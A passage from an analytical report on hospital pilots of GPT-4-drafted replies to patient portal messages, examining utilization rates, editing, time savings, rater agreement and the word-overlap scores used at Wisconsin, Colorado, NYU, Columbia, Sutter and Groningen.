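| Not used | 6,278 | 82.6% | – |

The 2.6% figure represents 202 nearly unedited messages out of all the drafts physicians were shown, including those they ignored. Physicians sent about 15% of the drafts they used nearly verbatim, and rewrote almost half beyond the team's threshold for "similar". The 2.6% better reflects how much nearly unedited text the tool produced, about one message per physician per month, while the 15% better reflects how closely physicians edited the drafts they used.

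Neither figure covers the nurses, because the team analyzed editing only for the physicians' two periods. If the whole group of 44 had also sent 15% of their used drafts nearly verbatim, the share of all drafts sent that way would have doubled to about 5%. It would be higher if nurses edited less than physicians.

The type of message probably matters at least as much as the role. In *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*, Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) studied a program for kidney transplant patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its software fills in templates approved by clinicians instead of drafting with a language model, and most of the messages are reminders. Nurses sent 72% of more than 22,000 suggestions unchanged. The share was 90% for appointment reminders but 16% for messages about abnormal readings, such as a high temperature.

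The Berlin nurses mostly dealt with unsuitable clinical drafts by not sending them. They used only a fifth of the drafts about abnormal readings, and sent four out of five of the ones they used without changes. When they edited a draft, they often added what they knew about the patient, and sometimes made the advice more urgent. Few drafts may go out nearly unchanged because clinicians edit them carefully or, as was mostly the case in Wisconsin, because they don't use them.

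### Colorado's nurses and the last visit's plan

*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger pilot at UCHealth, the University of Colorado's health system. From September 2023 to March 2024, GPT-4 wrote 21,323 drafts for nine clinics, six of them in primary care. Staff used 2,596, or 12%.

Colorado's 12%, like Wisconsin's 17.5%, is a share of drafts, whereas Stanford's utilization rate is a share of replies that had a draft available. Some of Colorado's drafts were probably for messages that nobody needed to answer. If staff replied to only half of the messages with drafts, the same 2,596 drafts would be 24% of replies. Colorado's 12% therefore does not show that its staff liked the drafts less than Stanford's did.

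The team surveyed users two weeks after the last clinic went live, and 69 answered. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

| | Nurses (12) | Medical assistants (14) | Physicians and advanced practice providers (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can reply more quickly | 92% | 50% | 46% |
| It is easier to express empathy in writing | 92% | 43% | 42% |
| There is minimal risk of giving incorrect information | 67% | 14% | 28% |
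| I can address more messages without forwarding | 75% | 21% | not asked |
| Net promoter score | 58 | −29 | −43 |

Only 12 nurses responded, so one different answer would change a percentage by about eight points. Still, the gap between roles is large, and the nurses' enthusiasm contrasts with the −60 that Stanford's primary care nurses gave. English and colleagues suggest that the groups receive different messages, with the harder ones going to physicians. Only five of the 43 physicians and advanced practice providers agreed that drafts rarely need significant edits, which fits the heavy rewriting in Wisconsin.

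Nurses' answers suggested that they forward fewer messages, which English and colleagues count as a benefit, and half of the nurses felt that the drafts helped them stay within their scope of practice. But when a nurse answers a message that would otherwise have gone to a physician, any advice taken from the draft replaces the physician's judgment. Nurses were also the group least worried about incorrect information. The team did not check whether nurses' replies to the messages they no longer forwarded were sound.

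The team revised the prompt several times during the pilot. It asked for shorter drafts and added the assessment and plan, which record the diagnosis and next steps, from the receiving clinician's last visit note. English and colleagues say this made some replies useful, but they give no utilization figures before and after the change.

Two examples show how the last visit note could help with drafting. A patient wrote that her hot flashes had subsided, and the draft encouraged her to continue the plant-based diet suggested in her last note. Another patient asked about "knuckle swallow in the morning". The draft took this to mean swelling, linked it to the rheumatoid arthritis in the last note, and advised continuing the prescribed drugs and making an appointment if the swelling persisted or got worse.

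In both cases, the decisions in the draft came from the clinician's own earlier plan, which is a better source than a model's general knowledge. But a plan can be out of date, and a new symptom may be the reason to change it. For example, morning swelling in a patient with rheumatoid arthritis can mean that the current drugs are not working well enough, and a draft based on the last plan will tend to leave them unchanged.

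Two other examples concern decisions that the notes could not settle. In one, a patient with a sudden watery discharge from one nostril asked whether to do anything before a checkup on the 20th. The draft raised the possibility of a spinal fluid leak and urged an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues considered this out of place in that clinic and noted that the model had no information about the clinic's specialty. They do not report what the clinician told the patient.

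In the other example, a patient offered to send a holiday gift basket, and the draft declined, citing professional boundaries. The team calls the reply appropriate in a comment beside the example, but in their discussion they call it an oversimplification because the American Medical Association's ethics code allows some gifts. Clinicians can easily miss that a courteous draft has made a choice for them.

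### Why reviewers accept drafts that clinicians ignore

Reviews of this research recommend revising prompts. Hu and colleagues call it consistently effective for improving drafts, and Guo and colleagues report that several studies favored adding the latest assessment. The evidence that it increases use of the drafts is mixed. Use rose from 12% to 20% after prompt refinements in New York, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, but fell in Wisconsin. Both comparisons were made over time, so clinicians' experience with the tool changed along with the prompt.

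The best result for prompt revision comes from a review exercise. In a 2024 paper from Sutter Health, Yan, Knapp and Leong revised a prompt over three rounds using comments from physicians and patient advisors. Physicians' acceptance of the drafts rose from 62% to 84% in a validation set of 200 messages. The team then tried the final prompt in the live health record, where reviewers rated 74% of drafts helpful.

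Hu and colleagues counted a draft as accepted if the physician chose to send or edit it rather than reject it, so Sutter's 84% acceptance rate includes drafts that needed editing. That rate is more than four times the share of drafts that physicians used in Wisconsin, although use there also included heavily edited drafts.

Part of the gap arises because a draft that a reviewer considers good enough to start from may still be more work for the physician at the inbox than typing a reply. A physician who already has a two-sentence answer in mind may type it faster than they could trim a long draft, even a good one.

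The reviewer also has to judge every draft, while the physician at the inbox can freely ignore one. The Sutter team tested its prompt on requests for medical advice, which generally need an answer, whereas the Wisconsin and Colorado counts may include drafts for messages that needed none.

The reviewers may also have been easier to please. Sutter drew its first 116 messages from the inboxes of five pilot physicians, and five physicians judged the drafts in testing. If these were the same people, which seems likely, the team had already adjusted the prompt to their preferences. Sixty-nine primary care clinicians later tried the tool, and 40 answered a survey. Most thought it could reduce the mental effort of handling messages, but only 41% thought it could save time.

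## NYU Langone, 2023 to 2024: ten months of inbox logs

In the autumn of 2023, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York ran two studies of the same drafting tool. In one, 16 physicians rated replies without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them, and they preferred 69% of the AI drafts to a blank page. In the other, which followed the live inbox, clinicians and support staff at first started from a draft in 12% of replies. The gap resembles the one between Sutter's reviewers and Wisconsin's physicians, but both NYU figures come from one health system in the same season.

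### What 75 people did with the drafts

Soumik Mandal and colleagues used audit logs to follow 75 clinicians and support staff from October 2023 to August 2024 in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, says the study covered more than 55,000 patient messages. Staff could start with an AI draft, begin from scratch or use their usual reply window. When the system showed a draft, they chose it 19.4% of the time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports this as a fifth of providers, but the figure is a share of replies, and a few heavy users could account for much of it.

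Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the prompts, most clearly among physicians. TechTarget describes a slow climb from October 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 19.4%. A steady climb with level message traffic would have produced an average of about 16%. The rate must have been near 20% for most of the messages, either because use jumped early or because most messages arrived late in the study. An early jump would suggest that the prompt mattered more than growing familiarity with the tool, while a late surge in messages would leave both explanations open.

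### Drafts for messages nobody answered

The software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages never got a response. Many probably didn't need a written one, because the patient was only saying thank you or someone phoned the patient or refilled the prescription instead. Some may also have gone to a colleague outside the group of 75.

If, as the published figures indicate, staff replied to 20% of messages and started from the draft in 19.4% of those replies, they used roughly 4% of all the drafts (0.20 × 0.194). If the count of 55,000 messages includes everything patients sent, staff wrote about 11,000 replies and started roughly 2,100 of them from a draft.

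The estimate assumes that the 19.4% is a share of replies, which it almost certainly is. If it were a share of all drafts, including those for unanswered messages, staff would have started from the draft in 97% of the replies they sent, and Mandal and colleagues would be unlikely to have called use low. The true share could be a little below 4% if the 19.4% leaves out replies that staff began in their usual window.

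Among messages that got a reply, NYU's software wrote about five drafts for each one that a clinician used, and Stanford's wrote about seven. Counting the unanswered messages as well raises NYU's figure to 26, so a health system needs to include them to work out what its drafts cost.

Colorado's staff may well have used drafts more than NYU's, because Colorado's 12% is a share of all drafts and NYU's 19.4% is a share of replies only. If 80% of Colorado's drafts had also been for messages that got no reply, staff would have started from the draft in 60% of their replies. That seems too high, given how critical the physicians were in the survey, so unanswered messages probably made up a smaller share of Colorado's count.

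The 4% covers only drafts that someone clicked to start from, and staff saw many more. Mandal and colleagues argue that these unneeded drafts add to review work, and they recommend generating drafts only for messages where they are likely to help. TechTarget suggests that these might be basic messages, for which staff are most likely to accept a draft. Emory later did nearly the opposite and limited drafts to requests for medical advice. Following TechTarget's suggestion would get more use from fewer drafts and keep the model away from most medical decisions. Emory's choice might save physicians more effort but carries more risk.

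### Twenty-four seconds

Replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Mandal and colleagues report this 6.76% difference as a reduction in turnaround time. Patients usually wait hours for an answer, so these medians almost certainly measure the time that staff spent handling the message. The reduction therefore doesn't mean that patients got their answers sooner. The study compares two kinds of reply in the same period, so the difference doesn't show improvement over the ten months.

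Staff decided which replies to start from a draft, and they may have picked the easier messages. A question about office hours takes less time to answer than one about chest pain, with or without a draft. The drafts could have saved less than 24 seconds per message, or no time at all.

Even if the saving is taken at face value, the time staff spend reading drafts could easily cancel it. At NYU's rates, staff answer 20 of every 100 incoming messages, four of them from a draft, and save 24 seconds on each of the four, or 96 seconds in all. Both medians probably include any time staff spent looking at the draft, so the 96 seconds has to cover all the reading of drafts, including those staff don't use. That allows about one second per draft if staff look at all 100, or about five seconds if they look only at the drafts for the 20 messages they answer. This estimate is rough because it treats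 medians as averages, but five seconds is close to the extra reading time per message that the San Diego team measured.

Mandal and colleagues estimate that reviewing a draft increases the time staff spend on a message by 135.42% compared with reading the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget. A message that takes 20 seconds to read would take 47 seconds with its draft. The researchers can't be certain whether staff read the drafts they did not use. San Diego's physicians had a median read time of about 25 seconds before the pilot, so reviewing a draft would have added more than 30 seconds per message at the estimated rate. Because they spent only five or six extra seconds, they must have skimmed or skipped most drafts.

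Skimming takes little time and is probably sensible for drafts that staff don't intend to use, but it is less reassuring for the ones they do. Reading a draft carefully enough to catch a wrong dose would use up the 24 seconds saved, so clinicians who save time may do so partly by checking less. The NYU logs don't record errors, so this explanation of the time savings is a guess.

Drafted replies also took slightly more steps in the inbox, counted as clicks and other logged actions.

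### Which drafts staff preferred

Mandal and colleagues compared the text of drafts that staff used with the text of those they didn't. Staff tended to choose drafts that were short, easy to read and full of information, and that sounded slightly more human and empathetic. Preferences for tone varied by role, with physicians tending to prefer concise, neutral text and support staff more receptive to warmth.

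The length result may instead reflect how simple the patient's question was. A model tends to write shorter drafts for simple questions, and those drafts are also easier to accept. Shortening the draft for a complicated question might not make anyone more willing to use it. An experiment that randomly gave staff long or short drafts for the same kinds of message could settle this, but the NYU team did not run one.

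The difference between roles matters for the medical advice in replies as well as their style. A draft's warmth does not indicate whether its advice is correct, and support staff have less medical training with which to judge it. If a pleasant tone makes them more likely to start from a draft, a prompt that makes drafts sound kinder will also put more of the model's advice into their replies. This may not matter if most of their replies are routine, but the logs do not separate routine replies from medical ones.

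A single prompt can't suit both physicians and medical assistants. NYU's researchers propose that future systems learn each user's style, so the tool could write plainly for a physician and more warmly for a medical assistant. In their earlier study, physicians in a single specialty disagreed almost completely about which drafts were worth using, so even this may not be enough.

### Sixteen physicians who could not agree

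For *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) emailed 1,189 addresses on an internal medicine list, and 16 primary care physicians volunteered. Between September and November 2023, each physician rated a random selection of patient messages paired with a reply. Each reply was either a GPT-4 draft or the one a physician, nurse or front-line staff member had sent, and the raters did not know which.

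The drafts came from a silent trial, in which the software wrote them using Epic's standard prompts but did not show them to staff. The drafts therefore could not have influenced the human replies in the study, which is harder to ensure once a tool is live.

The physicians gave 344 ratings to 243 replies, 126 written by AI and 117 by people. More than one physician rated some of the replies, and the last column of the table shows how closely those physicians agreed.

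| | AI drafts (175 ratings) | Human replies (169 ratings) | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Communication style, from 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 3.38 | 0.094 |
| Preferred to a blank page | 69% | 65% | 0.012 |

Only the difference in communication style was statistically significant, and it arose mainly because physicians' own replies scored poorly. Physicians may have had harder messages to answer. The AI drafts were harder to read, at about an eighth-grade level compared with between sixth and seventh grade for the human replies, and raters more often criticized the drafts as too long.

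When physicians marked down a human reply for its information, they most often called it incomplete (24 of 39 cases). They called AI drafts incomplete in 11 of 33 cases and irrelevant in ten. Of the 38 AI drafts they would not have used, they called 28 unhelpful. A few comments criticized the decision content, because some drafts gave too little weight to a problem's urgency and others proposed a course of action without enough justification.

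For questions that made sense on their own, physicians rated the AI drafts about as highly as colleagues' replies. NYU Langone went further than the study in a press release, announcing that the tool could answer patients as accurately as health professionals. The physicians gave one score for accuracy, completeness and relevance together, and nobody checked the replies against the patients' records. The team had also removed 199 of the 576 messages it reviewed, because a rater could not judge the reply without outside information such as a lab value. A model that sees little of the chart is most likely to make mistakes on those messages.

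Physicians would rather have started from a blank page than use 35% of the human replies, even though staff had sent those replies to the patients concerned. A utilization rate near 100% is therefore an unrealistic target for any drafting tool.

The measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies ÷ (variance between replies + variance among ratings of the same reply)

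Agreement among physicians was 0.012 on a scale where 1 means they always give the same reply the same rating and 0 means that knowing which reply they are rating doesn't help predict the rating. About 1% of the variation in the "better than a blank page" ratings came from differences between the replies. Physicians said yes to 67.0% of replies overall, and if one physician said yes to a reply, the chance that another would too rose only to 67.4%.

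Small and colleagues conclude that drafts need a personalized approach because physicians cannot agree on what makes one good. But the low agreement figure has other possible causes. Only 86 replies had more than one rater, so by a rough calculation the true agreement could be as high as 0.2. Even then, one physician's yes would raise the chance that the next also says yes only to about 74%. Agreement also comes out low when the replies are all about equally good, because raters have few real differences to agree on. Physicians may also disagree because whether a draft is better than a blank page depends partly on how fast they type.

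The case for personalization depends on whether physicians' disagreements about drafts are stable. A system could learn that one physician always likes short drafts and another always likes long ones, but it would have nothing to learn if the same physician would accept a draft on Monday and reject it on Thursday. Small and colleagues did not report whether each physician's verdicts held steady over time, which could be tested by showing some of the drafts to the same person twice. Stanford's very uneven rates of use suggest that people differ in how readily they use drafts, but they don't show whether each person's preferences among drafts are stable.

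A few physicians' opinions are a poor guide for revising a prompt. A standard formula gives the number of physicians who must rate each reply for their average rating to be reasonably stable (a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum). At an agreement of 0.11, the figure for information quality, that number is 19. It is about 190 at an agreement of 0.012, and would be nine or ten at 0.2. Sutter tested its revised prompt with only five physicians.

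### Who does the answering

Most of the early physician studies left out support staff, who saved more time than clinicians in a pilot outside NYU. From August 2023 to July 2024, *ChatGPT 4.0*, connected to Epic's record, drafted replies for 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 outpatient specialties. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* reports an average utilization rate of 38%, about twice NYU's. The rate was 43% for clinicians and 33% for scheduling staff. Starting from a draft saved an average of 13 seconds per message: 23 seconds for support staff and a negligible 3 seconds for clinicians.

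Both overall figures, 38% and 13 seconds, are exactly halfway between the figures for the two groups. The groups may have been the same size, or the team may have given them equal weight. Either way, 38% may not be the share of all messages that began from a draft. Stanford's two ways of averaging gave 20% and 14.5%, so the averaging method could explain some of the gap between 38% and NYU's 19.4%.

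The clinicians used drafts more but saved less time, the opposite of what one would expect if people used the tool for speed. A clinician's reply more often contains a medical judgment, and editing or checking that part can take as long as writing it. Scheduling messages are repetitive, so a draft that offers an appointment may need only a date. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review of generative AI in hospital work, compares this pilot with Stanford's, where burden fell but time did not, and concludes that how work feels and how long it takes are separate outcomes. The NYU clinicians used 43% of their drafts and saved three seconds on each, so they were probably getting some benefit other than time.

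Having a nurse or medical assistant answer a message that would otherwise have reached a physician saves the physician much more time than providing a draft. At NYU's median of 355 seconds per reply, one such message frees as much physician time as starting 15 replies from drafts, or about 120 at the three seconds per reply saved in the other pilot. The total work does not shrink, but medical assistants are paid less than physicians and are usually easier to hire.

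There is little evidence that drafts shift replies from physicians to nurses and support staff. TechTarget reports that NYU's researchers saw drafts allowing more messages to go to support staff, and nurses in the Colorado survey felt they could answer more messages without forwarding them. But neither the survey nor the NYU summary compares the share of messages that physicians answered before and after the drafts arrived. A fairly simple analysis of the inbox logs would show this.

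Health systems can also shift replies without drafting anything. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses AI to label incoming messages by subject and direct them to a suitable person. In a study of nearly 5 million messages over five months in 2023, the software labeled three-quarters of them, and regional staff resolved 1.5 million. According to Fierce Healthcare, that share was 31.9%, and the regional team consisted of medical assistants or telephone staff, pharmacists and other doctors. Because some of the work went to other doctors, 31.9% is an upper limit on the share that moved to less expensive staff. Still, no drafting pilot has shown as large an effect on physicians' inboxes. A hospital that introduces drafts and new routing in the same year, as some now do, will have trouble telling which change reduced physicians' messages.

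### Columbia: slower after the rollout, faster with a draft

The largest study of reply times appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in autumn 2026, and Yesil (2026) summarizes it in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*. The study covered 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York between March 2023 and May 2025. Turnaround time was 8.6% longer after the medical center turned on Epic's drafts across the whole organization in December 2024, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool for a reply. Overton, summarizing what appears to be the same study, reports the same direction for both results.

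The two results can both be true only if replies written without a draft took longer after the rollout. If clinicians used drafts for a fifth of their replies, as at NYU, the other four-fifths would have to take about 15% longer for the overall average to rise by 8.6%.

Extra reading can hardly explain the 8.6% rise in turnaround at Columbia. The researchers counted first responses and looked at which ones went out after hours, so turnaround there probably means the patient's wait for an answer, whereas the six minutes at NYU was handling time. If a patient typically waits ten hours, 8.6% is about 50 minutes, far longer than it takes to read a draft. Clinicians could still fall behind if the drafts slowed them a little on every message, because small delays build up in a queue. But message volume was growing nationally over the same years, so the rise after December 2024 may owe more to fuller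 inboxes than to the tool, depending on how well the researchers adjusted for the trend.

Yesil writes that simply making the system available led to longer delays, which is too strong a claim for a single-center observational study. The 29.5% figure overstates the drafts' benefit, because a clinician who sees a good draft for a simple question can answer it on the spot, but would probably have answered that question sooner than most anyway. In San Diego, where the team counted every reply a physician sent, reply time did not change significantly, and Stanford's logs showed no time saved either. The drafts' true effect on patients' waits is probably much closer to zero than either of Columbia's percentages.

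The tool had no significant overall effect on work outside clinic hours, with a change of 0.61 percentage points. Clinicians who used a draft were 3.67 points less likely to reply after hours to questions about test results that arrived during the day, but 4.52 points more likely to reply after hours to messages that arrived outside clinic hours.

Yesil's explanation is that the tool draws work into the evening because a ready-made draft makes it easier to answer from home. That is plausible, and health systems that want to protect clinicians' evenings should take it seriously. The cause could also run the other way, since clinicians who are already clearing their inbox at nine in the evening are tired and may be more willing to accept a draft. The after-hours results also changed with the definition of working hours, so neither explanation has firm support yet.

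## Groningen, 2024: how much of the draft was left in the message sent

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, by Charlotte Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, compared drafts with the messages clinicians sent at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, nearly three times Stanford's average rate. By the researchers' measure, clinicians kept at least 10% of the draft's text in only a quarter of all replies.

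### One hundred volunteers

The study ran from March 1 to June 19, 2024. The hospital invited clinicians in 14 specialties and gave drafts to those who completed an online course. The researchers describe the 100 participants as physicians in some places and clinicians in others. Together they sent 919 replies, about nine each.

The 919 replies are a small part of the hospital's traffic. When it launched the tool, the hospital reported more than 1,200 written questions from patients each week, which would make the replies about 5% of the total. *Het is logisch dat we hiermee als UMC voorop lopen*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine ICT&Health, gives a higher figure of more than 8,000 questions a month, which would make them about 3%. People who take a course to get a new tool are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the rate across the whole hospital, where the tool has since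 become available to everyone, may well be lower than 58%.

The team revised the prompts over three to six rounds, trying each version on at least 20 old patient messages per category. Six other physicians then tested the result for three months in a practice copy of the health record. Early drafts contained translation errors, such as "no ears" for hearing loss, which the team corrected at this stage. All specialties used the same prompts. To comply with European device law, the team also instructed the model not to give medical advice.

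As at Stanford, clinicians could not send a draft straight from the screen where it first appeared. This ensures that a clinician opens every draft before a patient gets it, but not that the clinician reads it closely.

### Counting the shared words

The team measured retention with ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, two scores that researchers developed for judging automatic summaries and translations. Both count the words that two texts share. ROUGE-1 divides that count by the length of the draft, so it shows how much of the draft survived. BLEU-1 divides it by the length of the sent message, so it shows how much of the message came from the draft. With *m* shared words, *d* words in the draft and *s* words in the sent message:

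ROUGE-1 = m ÷ d

BLEU-1 = (m ÷ s) × b

The factor *b* penalizes short messages. It equals 1 if the sent message is at least as long as the draft, and e^(1 − d/s) if it is shorter.

Suppose a patient asks when to return to work after an operation, and the draft reads, "You can go back to work on Monday." The clinician sends, "You can go back to work on Thursday if the wound is dry." The draft has eight words, the message has 13, and they share seven. ROUGE-1, the share of the draft's words that appear in the message, is 7/8, or 0.88. BLEU-1, the share of the message's words that appear in the draft, is 7/13, or 0.54. If the clinician had sent only "Go back to work on Thursday", the texts would share five words. ROUGE-1 would be 5/8, or 0.63. BLEU-1 would be 0.60, which is 5/6 multiplied by a penalty of 0.72 because the message is shorter than the draft.

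Neither score depends on word order. "Stop the aspirin and keep the warfarin" and "Keep the aspirin and stop the warfarin" contain the same words, so both scores are a perfect 1.

### From 529 clicks to 227 replies

The team suspected that some clinicians had clicked "start with draft" by accident and then deleted the text. To separate these cases, they used a BLEU-1 score of 0.1, which they describe as a 10% match, to divide the 529 replies that began from a draft. The scores and word counts in the table are medians.

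| | Replies | Share of all replies | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 | Words in draft | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 42% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 49 | 34 |
| Started from draft, match below 10% | 302 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.01 | 50 | 37 |
| Started from draft, match of 10% or more | 227 | 25% | 0.86 | 0.51 | 53 | 54 |

The researchers write in the abstract that the clinicians in the last row used "a large part of the suggested text", and a column heading elsewhere in the paper refers to the majority of the text. But the threshold is only 10%, which in a 54-word message is about five words, the length of "Please let us know if". Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that 43% of the drafts clinicians started from were sent mostly intact.

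The median ROUGE-1 score among the 227 replies was 0.86, so about 113 of them, or one in eight of all replies sent, contained at least 86% of the draft's words. The Wisconsin figure of 2.6% of drafts is for near-verbatim sending, a stricter standard, and the Groningen team did not publish a comparable figure.

Clinicians in the middle row of the table kept more than half of the draft's words, so use was not close to all or nothing. The typical reply in this group scored 0.58 on ROUGE-1, far above the 0.16 for replies started from blank, which share common words with the draft by chance.

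The two scores in the middle row also can't both be right. If a 37-word message contains 58% of the words in a 50-word draft, then about 29 of its 37 words match the draft. That gives a BLEU-1 score of about 0.55 after the penalty for short messages, but the reported median is 0.01. The other rows have the same problem, since by this arithmetic BLEU-1 should be about 0.15 for blank replies and 0.84 for the last row. Medians from different messages don't combine exactly, but that can't explain gaps this large.

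The likely explanation is a software setting. The team calculated the scores with NLTK, a free Python toolkit. Its standard BLEU function checks for matching runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results. If the texts share no run of four words, the score is zero, or close to zero if the user turns on a correction called smoothing. To get BLEU-1, the user has to change the default settings. If the team kept the defaults, their "10% match" picked out replies that kept whole phrases from the draft, and the 302 below it were replies in which clinicians kept many words but broke up the sentences.

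If this is correct, more of the draft's text reached patients than the 25% figure suggests, and accidental clicks are also unlikely to explain most of the 302. Clinicians in that group read for a median of 54 seconds before clicking, about as long as those who kept more of the draft, while clinicians who started from a blank reply read for 34 seconds. Someone who clicked the wrong button would have no reason to read for longer first.

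Another of the paper's measures, the percentage of "words adjusted", is less useful than it sounds. It is the difference in length between the draft and the sent message, divided by the length of the draft, so replacing every word with a different one would count as adjusting 0% of the text.

### Reading longer, writing less

Drafts saved no significant amount of time, even where clinicians kept the text. The table gives median times from the audit log.

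| | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from draft, match below 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from draft, match of 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Replies that kept text from the draft took 14 seconds less to write than replies started from a blank message, but clinicians spent 19 seconds longer reading before they began. Total time was four seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians in San Diego also spent longer reading once they had drafts.

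The comparison of 153 with 157 seconds favors the drafts because it leaves out the 302 replies in which the draft needed heavy rewriting. Clinicians can't be sure how much rewriting a draft will need when they decide whether to start from it. If the medians are treated as averages, all 529 replies that began from a draft took about 163 seconds, slightly longer than replies written from scratch.

In the group that kept more text, clinicians read for about as long whether the reply was short (56 seconds), medium (53) or long (55), although the typical draft grew from 34 words for short replies to 100 for long ones. Most people need at least 15 seconds to read 66 more words, so clinicians probably skimmed the long drafts before clicking and read them more fully in the reply window, where the median time rose from 43 to 145 seconds. How much of that time they spent checking rather than typing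 is unknown.

### From oncology to otolaryngology

Draft use varied widely between specialties. The table covers the nine with enough replies for the team to analyze. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Specialty | Replies | Started from draft | Match of 10% or more, share of drafts started | Match of 10% or more, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedics | 27 | 100% | 41% | 41% |
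| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% | 60% |
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 95 | 93% | 43% | 40% |
| Gynecology | 108 | 69% | 27% | 19% |
| Dermatology | 37 | 68% | 48% | 32% |
| Rheumatology and immunology | 240 | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Nephrology (kidney disease) | 68 | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Gastroenterology | 168 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% | 11% |

Specialties that often started replies from the AI draft did not always keep much of its text. Gynecologists started from more than two thirds of their drafts but kept the text in only about a quarter of those. Oncologists rarely started from a draft, but kept the text about half the time when they did. Gynecologists started from drafts far more often than nephrologists but kept less draft text across all replies.

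The researchers suggest that the drafts suited some specialties better because the questions differed and every specialty used the same prompts. That is plausible for oncology, where a general reply about treatment may be of little use. Clinicians' enthusiasm may also matter. Tom van der Laan, one of the study's authors, is an ear, nose and throat doctor and the hospital's chief medical information officer. Another author works in his department, and a third works in orthopedics, where clinicians started from every draft. If the authors or their close colleagues were among the users, the high rates in those departments may be weak evidence of how well the drafts fit the work.

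The 100 participants came from 14 specialties, or only about seven per specialty. A single clinician who answered many messages could determine a department's rate, and the eight oncology replies that kept text could all have come from the same person. The overall rate of 58% also depends on which departments sent the most replies. Rheumatology and gastroenterology sent 44% of all replies, and both had below-average rates.

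### Three weeks or four

The paper includes one draft with the reply the clinician sent, both in English translation. The patient had had norovirus, a common cause of stomach flu, and was going to send in a stool sample. The model's 38-word draft contained confirmation that the virus can remain in stool for up to three weeks after symptoms and a recommendation to send the sample after that.

The physician's reply has 81 words. Of these, 34 are in sympathy and closing lines, such as "Get well soon!" Another 21 repeat the three-week figure and mention that the sample is for a calprotectin test. The remaining 26 contain the medical decisions, which are to wait until four weeks after the virus and, if the result is high, to consider further tests for viruses and bacteria.

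The extra week matters because the test measures calprotectin, a protein that rises when the gut is inflamed. Doctors use it to help tell inflammatory bowel disease from irritable bowel syndrome. It also rises during stomach infections, so a test during or just after one can mislead, according to NHS Scotland. The physician had to consider when the inflammation would have settled, whereas the advice in the draft was based on how long the virus stays in the stool. A sample sent too early could lead to further tests that the patient doesn't need.

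Clinicians disagree about how long to wait. NHS Lothian's *Faecal Calprotectin* (2018), guidance for treating children in part of Scotland, rules out the test within four weeks of an obvious gut infection. Fletcher and Wallace, in *faecal calprotectin*, recommend waiting two weeks. Three weeks would not have been reckless advice, but choosing between two, three and four is a clinical judgment. The model made that choice in the draft even though the team had instructed it to give no medical advice.

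The physician changed the advice but kept the three-week figure, slightly changing its meaning from how long the virus remains in stool to how long it is contagious. Three weeks may be too low for how long it remains in stool. Atmar, Opekun and colleagues (2008), in *Norwalk Virus Shedding after Experimental Human Infection*, found that experimentally infected volunteers shed norovirus in their stool for up to eight weeks. The draft begins by agreeing with the figure, so the patient had probably raised it, and the physician may have been answering the patient rather than copying the draft.

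The wording changed more than the advice did. Van der Laan had predicted in the hospital's announcement that AI would add the empathy that busy clinicians leave out, but here the draft had none and the physician added it.

Overlap scores, like Wisconsin's edit distance, cannot distinguish changes in advice from changes in wording. The table compares the reply with three hypothetical versions, scored on the English text.

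| Version sent to the patient | Advice about the sample | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | Wait three weeks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Draft with "three" changed to "four" | Wait four weeks | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Whole draft plus the physician's sympathy and closing lines | Wait three weeks | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Reply the physician sent | Wait four weeks, with a plan for a high result | 0.45 | 0.21 |

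Changing the medical advice lowers both scores by only 0.03, while adding kind words to the same advice cuts BLEU-1 almost in half. The reply the physician sent shares 17 words with the draft, mostly words such as "the", "to" and "is". Another is "get", which the draft uses about getting accurate results and the physician uses in "Get well soon". With NLTK's standard settings, the BLEU score for this reply would be zero because it shares no run of four words with the draft. With the simplest smoothing, it would be about 0.02.

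Other researchers have found the same weakness in clinical text. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of AI-written visit notes, planted errors in notes to see which scores would detect them. Moving a sentence from the plan into the patient's history left ROUGE-1 unchanged, while deleting text at random lowered it by 0.081. *WER is Unaware* (2025) compared several families of scores on speech-recognition errors in conversations with patients. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU were the worst at separating harmful errors from harmless ones. Scores that use a language model to compare meaning did better, but none was reliable.

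The Groningen team acknowledge that their scores miss synonyms and paraphrases, and say they avoided meaning-based scores partly because these need a lot of computing power. For 919 short messages, the computing would have been modest. The most useful check would be for two physicians to read each of the 227 replies that kept more of the draft and record whether the advice had changed. At a minute per reply, that would take each of them less than four hours.

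## The Boston experiment: whether the draft changed the medical advice

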